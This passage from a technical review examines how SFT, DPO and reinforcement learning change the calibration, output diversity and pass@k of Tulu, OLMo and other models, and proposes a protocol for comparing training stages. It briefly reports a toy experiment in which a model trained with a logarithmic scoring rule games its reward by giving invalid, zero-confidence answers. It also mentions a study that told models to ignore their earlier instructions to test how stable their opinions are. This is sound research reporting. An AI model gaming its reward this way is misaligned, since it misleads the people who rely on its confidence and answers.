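$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. With 4 correct answers out of 16 and *k* = 4, 495 of the 1,820 possible groups contain none, so the estimate is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 0.73. Putting 4/16 into the simpler formula would give 0.68. The simpler formula is too low on average, while the formula with groups is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out.

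How quickly pass@k rises depends on how a model's successes are spread over the problems:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always solves half the problems and never the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves every problem with a 20% chance | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The model in the top row is better for someone who wants a single answer, but the other model has the higher success rate with four or more attempts, so it is better for someone who can check answers automatically. A benchmark that reports only pass@1 would rank the two models in the wrong order for the second user.

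A high pass@k isn't always a sign of ability, since random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@16 of 0.99. The measure is more informative when there are too many possible answers to guess, as with a program that has to pass its tests.

Karouzos and colleagues report pass@k for code. Their MBPP results give some support to the idea that later training stages raise the success rate on a single attempt but lower it over many attempts.

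| MBPP | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 23.9% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 54.0% |
| Instruct SFT | 32.3% | 47.5% | 52.1% | 54.8% |
| Instruct DPO | 32.9% | 47.9% | 51.8% | 53.6% |
| Instruct final | 37.8% | 48.9% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Think final | 44.1% | 53.7% | 56.1% | 58.0% |

Instruct's pass@1 rose at every stage, by 14 points in total, while its pass@16 ended slightly below the base model's. Between SFT and the final model, pass@16 fell by 1.6 points, which is 8 problems out of 500 and could be due to chance. It is fairly clear that almost all of Instruct's improvement was in reliability, because the base model could already solve about as many problems when given sixteen attempts.

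Think's reinforcement learning stage raised pass@16 from 52.8% to 58.0%, along with pass@1, so a gain in pass@1 does not always come with a loss in pass@16. On HumanEval, Instruct's pass@16 also rose at every stage, reaching 98.2% compared with Think's 95.7%, although Think was better on a single attempt. The HumanEval results deserve less weight because about 30% of the benchmark's text overlaps with Instruct's SFT data, compared with 1% for MBPP.

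### Tulu 3.1 during reinforcement learning

Sixteen attempts may be too few to show what reinforcement learning removes. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) drew 512 answers per problem and calculated pass@k for up to 256 attempts. They tested Tulu 3.1 8B on AMC-23, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. They had the DPO checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began and checkpoints saved during that stage.

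On AMC-23, the model scored higher at pass@16 after 2,400 steps of RLVR than the DPO checkpoint it started from, but at pass@256 it scored lower than both that checkpoint and earlier checkpoints from the same RLVR run. Li and colleagues read this as support for earlier work by Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtake RLVR-trained models when both get many attempts. But the usual version of AMC-23 has 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points and a small gap could come from one or two problems.

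This result can be consistent with the studies of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, in which reinforcement learning after DPO barely changed output diversity, because the two kinds of measurement respond to different parts of the distribution. Suppose the correct answer to a hard problem has a probability of 1%, and training cuts it to 0.1%. The answer would appear in only about 2% of pairs of samples before training, so the average distance between samples would hardly change, but the chance of finding it in 256 attempts would fall from 92% to 23%.

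Li and colleagues also looked for a change inside the network that might accompany this loss. A language model turns its input text into a vector, a long list of numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. The researchers collected these vectors for many texts and measured their effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary. The formula is the same as for the Vendi score, with the share of variance along each direction in place of the eigenvalues. The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 10 if it is spread equally over ten directions.

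Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher rank helps a model search more widely, so the fall during RLVR would explain the loss at pass@256. But while effective rank was rising during SFT and DPO, Tulu 3's first-token entropy fell sharply and its stories became less varied. Effective rank is therefore evidently not a proxy for output diversity, and it may have nothing to do with the loss at pass@256. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

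The checkpoints saved within the stage are useful even if this explanation is wrong. Comparing the DPO checkpoint with the final model shows only the total effect of reinforcement learning. Earlier RLVR checkpoints also beat the later one at pass@256, so at least part of the decline must have happened after those checkpoints. The algorithm and the source of the training problems also stay the same within one run, so this comparison is cleaner than one between SFT and DPO, where the data and the loss function change together.

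With enough saved checkpoints, one could plot pass@1 and pass@256 against the amount of training. If pass@1 rose early and pass@256 fell only later, a developer could stop in between and keep most of the pass@1 gain and most of the original pass@256. If pass@256 fell as pass@1 rose from the start, stopping early would only shrink both the gain and the loss. The plot would be much more reliable with a larger set of problems than AMC-23.

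## Separating the training stage from prompt format and sampling

Researchers usually give a base model plain text to continue, often with a few solved examples, and give every later checkpoint questions in a chat template. Comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint therefore also compares two prompts. Many measurements show the largest change at SFT, and the different prompts may account for part of it. Comparisons of SFT with DPO and of DPO with RLVR normally avoid this problem because the template stays the same.

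Sampling settings can also make the same checkpoint look varied or repetitive, and even calibrated or overconfident.

### Removing the chat template

Huang and colleagues tested how much of the rise in confident errors comes from the chat template. They asked post-trained models each factual question both in that template and in a bare prompt like those base models receive. The table gives the number of confident errors.

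| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare prompt | Bare prompt relative to base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. But removing the template eliminated 85% of the extra errors for Llama 3 (529 of 619), 66% for Qwen3 and 49% for Mistral. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the change in weights accounts for the vast majority of the increase. The weights look more important when comparing ratios, but even then Llama 3's 35-fold increase splits into a factor of six for the weights and another factor of six for the template.

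The prompts also differed in more than the template. The base models got an instruction to reply with only the name, followed by two solved examples, while the bare prompt for the post-trained models had neither. Without the instruction, a chat model may well reply in a full sentence, and long answers rarely reach 0.95, so the bare prompt could make the effect of the weights look too small. The counts also match the paper's breakdown by question set, but that breakdown conflicts with the paper's main comparison.

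The control did not include Tulu 3, whose confident errors rose about fourfold at SFT. In the three models tested, switching from the bare prompt to the template multiplied confident errors by 1.9 to 5.9. If Tulu 3's base model got a plain prompt and its SFT checkpoint got a template, the change of prompt alone could explain the rise at SFT. If the template stayed the same after that, the prompt can't explain the later increases at DPO and RLVR.

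The evidence that the weights matter is better for OLMo 2 7B, because Jang and colleagues got almost the same result with a fixed prompt as with the chat template. But they tested only one task, in which the model draws from a stated distribution.

### The template's effect on calibration

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) controlled for the template more cleanly in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave the base and post-trained versions of six models the same plain prompt for MMLU questions, then ran the post-trained versions again in their chat templates. They calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four options, so their figures aren't comparable with those that use only the chosen answer.

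| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Template's share of the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% | 16% |

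On average, the change in weights added 13.1 percentage points to the error and the template added 2.7. The split differs greatly between families, though, and in both Llama 3.1 models the template accounts for about half of the rise. Ai2 built Tulu 3 on Llama 3.1, but with its own data and template, so these shares may not apply to it.

### Who seems to have given the answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They inserted each of a question's four options, one at a time, as an answer in either the assistant's message or the user's. They then measured the model's confidence that the answer was correct in three ways: the probability of "true" when they asked whether it was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

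Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's message. Averaged over the six models, the difference was 15.8 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for the stated percentage and 26.8 for the phrases. The difference varied a lot between models. For the stated percentage, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 in Qwen3 30B.

The researchers call this an ownership bias, but the models hadn't written these answers. The bias depends on where the answer appears in the conversation, and a pure text predictor might show it too. People who have just given an answer usually stand by it when asked, so a model that predicts what the assistant will say next should predict high confidence.

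As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model how confident it is. In their test, this lowered ECE by 9.8 to 26.1 points on average, depending on how they measured confidence. Some of that gain may arise because three-quarters of the answers in the test were wrong, and almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence across the board will reduce ECE on such a set. In ordinary use, the model is asked about the answer it chose, which is right far more often, so the gain could be smaller.

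The study covers no Tulu or OLMo checkpoints and no intermediate stages, so we don't know whether the effect appears at SFT or later. Running the same two prompts on Tulu 3's SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints would answer this.

### Suppressing the written reasoning

Olmo 3 Think's written reasoning is another difference in format, and it may be the reason the final answers are alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tests this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that all three Think checkpoints go straight to the answer.

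| Final Think model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Average distance with reasoning | Average distance without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 79% | 71% | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| GSM8K | 93% | 75% | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| MBPP | 44% | 24% | 0.089 | 0.083 |
| MATH algebra | 77% | 49% | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| MATH geometry | 51% | 20% | 0.122 | 0.089 |
| HumanEval | 88% | 56% | 0.117 | 0.060 |

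Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on these six tests, but variety did not recover, and on HumanEval variety halved. On CRUXEval, however, accuracy rose from 16% to 28%.

The paper's tables show that summaries recovered substantial variety without reasoning, although its text reports no recovery on any task. For Reddit posts, the average distance between summaries rose from 0.161 with reasoning to 0.323 without it, close to the base model's 0.353. For CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 in the base model. Much of this extra variety was probably poor writing, since a judge model preferred Think's news summaries to the reference 98% of the time with reasoning but only 50% without it. On the other twelve tasks, the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

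So on most tasks, writing out the reasoning doesn't make Think's answers alike. But Ai2 never trained these checkpoints to answer after an empty reasoning section, and the researchers call the test out-of-distribution. The test can't show how varied the model's answers would have been if Ai2 had trained it on the same answers without the reasoning.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model that gives the same joke every time may still be able to write others. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. They expect a model whose output has narrowed to give the most typical joke when asked for one, and something closer to the spread it learned in pretraining when asked for a distribution.

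Their explanation for the narrowing starts with the people who rate responses. If raters prefer familiar text, the reward contains an extra term, α times the logarithm of the base model's probability. Putting this into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\bigl(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta\bigr),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

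Among equally good responses, training then raises every probability to the power γ and rescales. If α equals β, γ is 2, which gives the squaring in the earlier three-answer example. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses that raters judged equally correct, and got 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Both values are positive, which means raters favoured the more typical response. This bias could explain sharpening during preference training, but not any narrowing at SFT, which uses no preferences.

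*Verbalized Sampling* tracks the diversity of Tulu 3 70B's responses across its training stages, measured as the average embedding distance between responses and given as a percentage. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. When the prompt asked for several responses and their probabilities, diversity stayed at about 15% after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity, which is 15 divided by 22.5. But the DPO checkpoint already had 24% of the base model's diversity with ordinary requests, so the new prompt recovered about 56% of what had been lost. The base model received only the ordinary request, so the comparison again changes both the checkpoint and the prompt.

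The stated probabilities may also matter less than the list itself, since Jang and colleagues got closer matches to their target distributions just by asking for 20 draws in one reply. Zhang and colleagues also tested plain lists. These results are averages over several models, none from the Tulu family.

| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
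| Poems, diversity | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Questions with many right answers, share of answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Asking for a list produced about three-fifths of the gain for stories, two-thirds for poems and nearly all of it for the questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from also asking for probabilities. When models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities raised the share of possible answers found by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

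The Tulu 3 result still shows that a different prompt can elicit a good deal of variety from a post-trained model. But this doesn't improve the model's predictions on the original request, and sampling one continuation at a time still gives the narrow distribution.

### Temperature and top-p

Researchers can compute first-token entropy or the probability of an answer letter directly from the model's next-token probabilities, without sampling. But cosine distance, pass@*k* and semantic confidence require sampled answers, which depend on the temperature and top-p settings. Top-p restricts sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*.

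The three-answer example shows how much this can matter. The model is calibrated and gives its answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose each answer is one token and a researcher estimates everything from samples.

| | Temperature 1, no cut-off | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of samples for each answer | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.23, 0.04 | 0.76, 0.24, 0 |
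| Accuracy of one sample | 46% | 51% | 53% |
| Apparent ECE | 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Chance that two samples differ | 54% | 41% | 36% |
| pass@16 | 98% | 94% | 90% |

The weights are the same in every column, but the results in the last column resemble those of a post-trained model, with higher accuracy on one attempt, overconfidence, less variety and less success over many attempts. Top-p also caps pass@*k*, because the third answer is correct on a tenth of the questions and the cut-off prevents it from ever being sampled.

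A cut-off can also make a model's errors look more rigid than they are. For each confident error, Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. In 68.4% of cases the model repeated the same wrong answer, which they interpret as a sign of rigid errors. But if a three-token answer has a geometric mean token probability of 0.95, none of its tokens can have a probability below about 0.86. A temperature of 0.7 raises that minimum to about 0.93, and top-p then discards every alternative. The model therefore has to repeat the answer, even if alternatives originally had 14% of the probability.

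For Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 at every checkpoint, even though the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, so that differences in sampling couldn't explain differences between stages. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled OLMo 2 at temperature 1.0 with no cut-off. Those samples follow the model's own probabilities, which is appropriate for studying it as a predictor, but they also include more incoherent text from the base model. Both choices are defensible, but the two studies' percentages for each stage aren't directly comparable.

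To test how much their sampling settings mattered, Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at temperature 1.0. Its average distance was 11% lower at their chosen settings than in this check, a small difference next to the 62% that Think lost at SFT. However, the check also lowered top-p from 0.95 to 0.7, which narrows the distribution while the higher temperature widens it, so the 11% is the net result of two opposing changes. The difference also varied by task, from about a third lower at their chosen settings on MBPP to 10% higher on news summaries. They didn't repeat the check on any post-trained checkpoint, so we don't know how the gap between stages would change.

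### Response length

Response length affects both Huang and colleagues' confidence score and Khoriaty and colleagues' surprise per byte, and it depends on which questions are asked. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, one Mistral checkpoint made confident errors on 13.2% of 2,000 questions, compared with 7.25% of the full set. They cite answer length as an explanation, since correct answers averaged 3.2 tokens in the pilot and 4.5 in the full set. The pilot also favoured well-known subjects, so length may not be the only reason.

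For Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results, because tasks with answers of similar length had very different variety. GSM8K answers averaged 137 words, with an average distance of 0.128, while TruthfulQA answers averaged 142 words, with an average distance of 0.262. But this comparison is between tasks and averages over all the models. Ruling out length as an explanation for a change between training stages would require comparing checkpoints on the same task, using responses of matched length.

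### A protocol for comparing stages

A fair comparison needs little beyond the released checkpoints and some extra computing time.

1. Compare each checkpoint with the one whose weights it started from, on the same questions.
2. Run every checkpoint, including the base model, with one plain prompt that contains the same instruction and solved examples. Then run them all again in the chat template. If the base model can't handle the markup, use a plain transcript with named speakers for the second run.
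3. Calculate the change at each stage within one prompt format. If the two formats disagree, report both results, because the effect of the stage then depends on the prompt.
4. Where the measure allows it, read probabilities directly from the model. Otherwise sample at temperature 1 with no cut-off, then repeat at the settings people normally use, changing them for every checkpoint at once.
5. Report the length of the responses and the share that are valid at each checkpoint. Repeat the measurement on responses cut to equal length, and once more with the same supplied opening.
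6. For models that reason first, score the reasoning and the final answer separately.
7. Try several wordings of each request, including one that asks for a list, and give the list request to the base model too.

With four checkpoints, two prompt formats and two sampling settings, steps 2 to 4 take sixteen runs per set of questions. If that is too many, the most useful run to add to the usual comparison is the SFT checkpoint with the base model's exact prompt, because the usual comparison changes the prompt between the base and SFT checkpoints.

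## What released checkpoints cannot show, and what retraining adds

Even with identical prompts and sampling settings, comparing two neighbouring checkpoints shows only what happened when Ai2 ran one stage once, with one dataset, at one point in the sequence. To find out whether DPO would have the same effect under other conditions, someone has to retrain a model, changing only the data, the stage order or the random seed. Several groups have done so, mostly with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

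### Three methods on the same problems

Both the loss function and the training examples change between Tulu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints, so either could have caused the ten-point rise in calibration error. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, kept the examples nearly constant. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three separate runs, one each with SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt). Each run had 1,600 steps and drew on the same 35,000 examples.

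On classification and multiple-choice tasks, the confidence measure is the probability of the chosen label. On maths and trivia questions, the model wrote an answer and then output "Yes" or "No" to whether that answer was correct. Confidence there is the probability of "Yes". AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

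| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about four-fifths, while GRPO and DPO each cut it by less than a third. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade calibration, but ECE fell after both, and AUROC got worse only after DPO. Alibaba had already trained this model with reinforcement learning, so it was overconfident before the experiment began. The results show that SFT can correct overconfidence and that GRPO and DPO mostly don't. Showing that GRPO and DPO make a calibrated model overconfident would require starting the same three runs from a base model.

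Xie and colleagues sorted the model's answers to trivia questions into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, answers in the fifth group had an average confidence of 0.01 and were right 44% of the time, while those in the sixth had an average confidence of 0.96 and were right 67% of the time. After SFT, answers in the fifth and sixth groups had average confidences of 0.46 and 0.64 and were right 44% and 64% of the time.

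A reward for correct verdicts should produce this jump. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is *p* for saying "Yes" and 1 − *p* for saying "No". The best policy is to always say "Yes" if *p* is above one half and "No" if it is below, so the probability of "Yes" shows only which side of one half *p* is on. Before the experiment, the jump was in the wrong place, since the model had a confidence of 0.98 in a group of answers that were right only 34% of the time. GRPO moved the jump to about one half but did not smooth it out.

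The test questions came from the same sources as the training examples, which favours SFT because cross-entropy should work best on such questions. For maths and trivia, Xie and colleagues used an empty string as the rejected response in the DPO data. Ordinary preference pairs, such as those for Tulu 3, contain two real answers and might affect confidence differently.

SFT doesn't do best on every measure. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of maths problems in three ways. In SFT, the model learned from a stronger model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions, and training moved its probability for each token towards the stronger model's.

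The researchers measured the model's confidence, meaning how concentrated its next-token probabilities were, before, during and after the written reasoning. A different training method produced the most useful confidence signal at each stage. Before the reasoning, confidence predicted whether the model would solve the problem with an AUROC of 0.64 after distillation, 0.53 after SFT and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. During the reasoning, the SFT model's confidence was the most useful for stopping bad attempts early. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, stopping low-confidence attempts raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using only 30% of the tokens. After the reasoning, voting among only the most confident tenth of solutions raised the reinforcement learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

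These figures measure how well confidence ranks problems or answers, not calibration, because the score isn't a probability. Some also depend on very few problems. For example, the reinforcement learning model's worst AUROC, 0.18, comes from AMC-23, where a majority vote solved 87% of the problems and probably left only about five unsolved.

### Changing the order of the stages

Apertus 1.5 was trained with RLVR before DPO, the reverse of Ai2's order. Its data and base model also differ, so comparing it with Ai2's models can't isolate the effect of order.

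Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, themselves varied the order of the training stages. They trained OLMo 2 7B and two other base models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They measured opinions, not calibration or variety. The training data were survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. The share of examples giving one group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% across versions of the data.

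On questions covered by the training data, all five paths amplified the imbalance. For example, a model whose training examples gave the Democratic answer 70% of the time might agree with Democrats on 90% of the questions. Some amplification is inevitable when only the top answer is counted, since a calibrated model that gives one option a 70% probability will pick it every time. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the full answer distributions, which suggests the amplification is not just an effect of counting top answers.

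The paths that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters, because the two paths that contain both gave different results. However, only the final stage used unbalanced data, so those paths also differ in which method was trained on it. The two paths that end in GRPO give a more informative comparison, and there GRPO amplified the imbalance less after DPO than straight after SFT. They suggest that after DPO nearly all of a model's samples choose the same option, which leaves GRPO with almost no differences in reward to learn from.

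If the same thing happens in Ai2's lineages, RLVR may have so little effect on variety partly because DPO has already narrowed the model. The RL-Zero models are some evidence against this, since they also changed little but never went through DPO.

Liu and colleagues also found that an earlier training stage can leave effects that a measurement of the final model misses. They took Llama 3.1 models that ended up equally close to both parties and told each one to ignore its earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer. Models that had been neutral since their first stage switched on 58% of the questions, while models that had favoured one party after the first stage and become neutral only through a second switched on 5–7%.

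An equivalent experiment for calibration and variety could start from Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint and run DPO and RLVR in both orders on Ai2's public data. It still would not show how DPO affects a base model without SFT. Liu and colleagues always began with SFT because the models first had to learn to answer with an option number.

### A reward for accurate confidence

RLVR usually rewards correct answers and nothing else, so the released checkpoints can't show what reinforcement learning would do to calibration under another reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried one that also scores the model's stated confidence. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *a* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

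$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model can't gain by giving a bad answer and reporting low confidence in it.

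Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic score, a model whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right gets a negative reward on average whenever that chance is below about 65%. It could get a reward of zero instead by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so it had perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34% of the time. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fall into this pattern, and was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the one trained with the Brier score.

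Most of their experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, but they also trained the final release of OLMo 2 7B further on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested the resulting model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
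| As released | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 47.8% | 0.48 |
| After a correctness reward | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| After a reward for correctness and confidence | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 49.3% | 0.20 |

The two rewards led to nearly the same accuracy on HotpotQA, but the model trained with the correctness reward had more than four times the expected calibration error (ECE). Its ECE was 0.38, the same as that of a model that always states 100% confidence and is right 62% of the time. The released OLMo 2 already had an ECE of 0.79, so the correctness reward did not make it more overconfident. The error fell because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed very high.

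On HotpotQA, the new reward mostly improved the model's average confidence. Its Brier score was 0.24, and a model that stated 61% confidence in every answer would have scored the same. Its AUROC was 0.58, so its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. It did somewhat better on the other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.53 after the correctness reward. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03 and AUROC was 0.69.

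The model trained for confidence also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty, while the other model did not. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the analysis accounted for only a small part of the difference in calibration. Without it, the ECE of the model trained for confidence rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the other model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

This reward applies to a confidence number the model writes, not to the probabilities of its answers, so it does not restore the properties of a good predictor. A model that maximised this reward would always give its most probable answer and state that answer's chance of being right. Its stated confidence would be calibrated, but twenty samples to the same question would all contain the same answer.

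### How much would a second run differ?

Ai2 usually released one run of each stage. Researchers mostly calculate error ranges for these checkpoints by resampling questions or responses. These ranges estimate how the same checkpoint might do on other questions, but don't include how much results would vary between training runs with the same recipe.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that behaviour on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between 1B models that differed only in the seed for OLMo 2 1B's SFT and DPO recipe, and at 0.811 between models whose pretraining seeds differed. This suggests that rerunning post-training with a new seed would change behaviour little, but findings from a single lineage may still depend on the pretraining run that all its checkpoints share. A pattern that appears in all four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints could be specific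 to that run.

Pretraining seeds also affect a model's predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far next-token distributions differ between models trained with different seeds. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly became more alike again. This last phase was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. The models agreed least on rare words and on content words such as nouns. The seed may therefore affect which tree or cheese a model names as its favourite more than it affects the model's grammar.

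Ai2 reduced some of this randomness for the larger OLMo 2 models. Shi and colleagues note that the 7B, 13B and 32B base models are each an average of several runs of midtraining, the last part of pretraining, each with the data in a different order.

How much fine-tuning results vary between seeds depends on what one measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one fine-tuning recipe on a 35B model. The scores varied more between seeds than with any change of data or recipe the paper tested, but the length and language of the model's reasoning hardly changed. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), three DPO runs of a 1.5B model scored between 48.2% and 49.6% on GSM8K, but two runs of a 3B model scored 12.4% and 16.5%.

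*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a measure closer to calibration, the AUROC of a model's confidence on trivia questions, which was 0.619, 0.627 and 0.635 after three SFT runs with different seeds. If calibration error varies by a similar amount, the ten-point rise in Tulu 3's ECE at DPO is far too large to be due to the seed. But RLVR changed that ECE by less than a tenth of a point, and a second run could easily change it by more in either direction. Nobody seems to have published the spread of ECE across repeated runs of Tulu 3's stages.

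A sensible rule is to count a change as an effect of a stage only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applies this rule to measurements inside the network. The repeated runs have to vary everything that chance could have changed. In that paper, the order of the examples changed with the seed in the SFT runs but not in the DPO runs, which is partly why DPO looks more consistent than SFT.

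### Instruction data in the base model

Ai2's base models are only roughly predictors of ordinary text, though studies of post-training usually treat base models that way. Walsh and colleagues report that OLMo 2's midtraining data came from a pool that included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The pool also included questions and answers from Stack Exchange and 10.7 billion tokens of maths data, much of it synthetic. The maths data made up about a fifth of the smallest mixture Ai2 drew from this pool and about a tenth of the largest.

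Olmo 3's midtraining went further. Ettinger and colleagues list the contents of its 100 billion tokens, which include the following:

| Data in Olmo 3's midtraining | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Tulu 3's SFT data | 1.1% |
| FLAN | 5.0% |
| Nine sets of written reasoning | 8.3% |
| Three sets of synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |

Ettinger and colleagues say they included the instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They also put candidate base models through SFT and used the results to help choose the mixture, so they selected the base model partly for how well it would respond to later stages. They replaced Tulu 3's chat markers with blank lines between messages, so the base model had seen many assistant-style answers, but not in the chat template.

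About 6% of the tokens in this data are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit threads. If Olmo 3's base model is well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, practice with the format may be part of the reason. Another 1.9% are reasoning traces from QwQ, which also wrote many of the SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think. Comparing the base model with Think SFT therefore misses any effect that QwQ's traces had already had on the base model. The RL-Zero models skip SFT, but they start from the same base model, so they don't show what reinforcement learning does to a pure text predictor either.

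Measuring the checkpoint from just before midtraining would help, and Ai2 has released such checkpoints. But midtraining also lowers the learning rate towards zero, which can improve a model's predictions regardless of the data. Ai2 avoids this problem when it tests a dataset. It continues training a model on 5 billion tokens of the new data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compares the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text under the same schedule. Ettinger and colleagues report benchmark scores for these short runs. Running the same comparison with FLAN or the reasoning traces, and measuring calibration and variety, would show how much of the narrowing happens before post-training officially begins.

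### Small models trained on other models' answers

Most of the measurements come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a method's effect can change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that SFT raised a 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy by 23 points and DPO raised it by 18. At 7B, DPO helped more, raising accuracy by 8 points while SFT raised it by less than 1. These results are for accuracy, but the stage that affects calibration most at 8B may likewise not be the one that affects it most in a much larger model.

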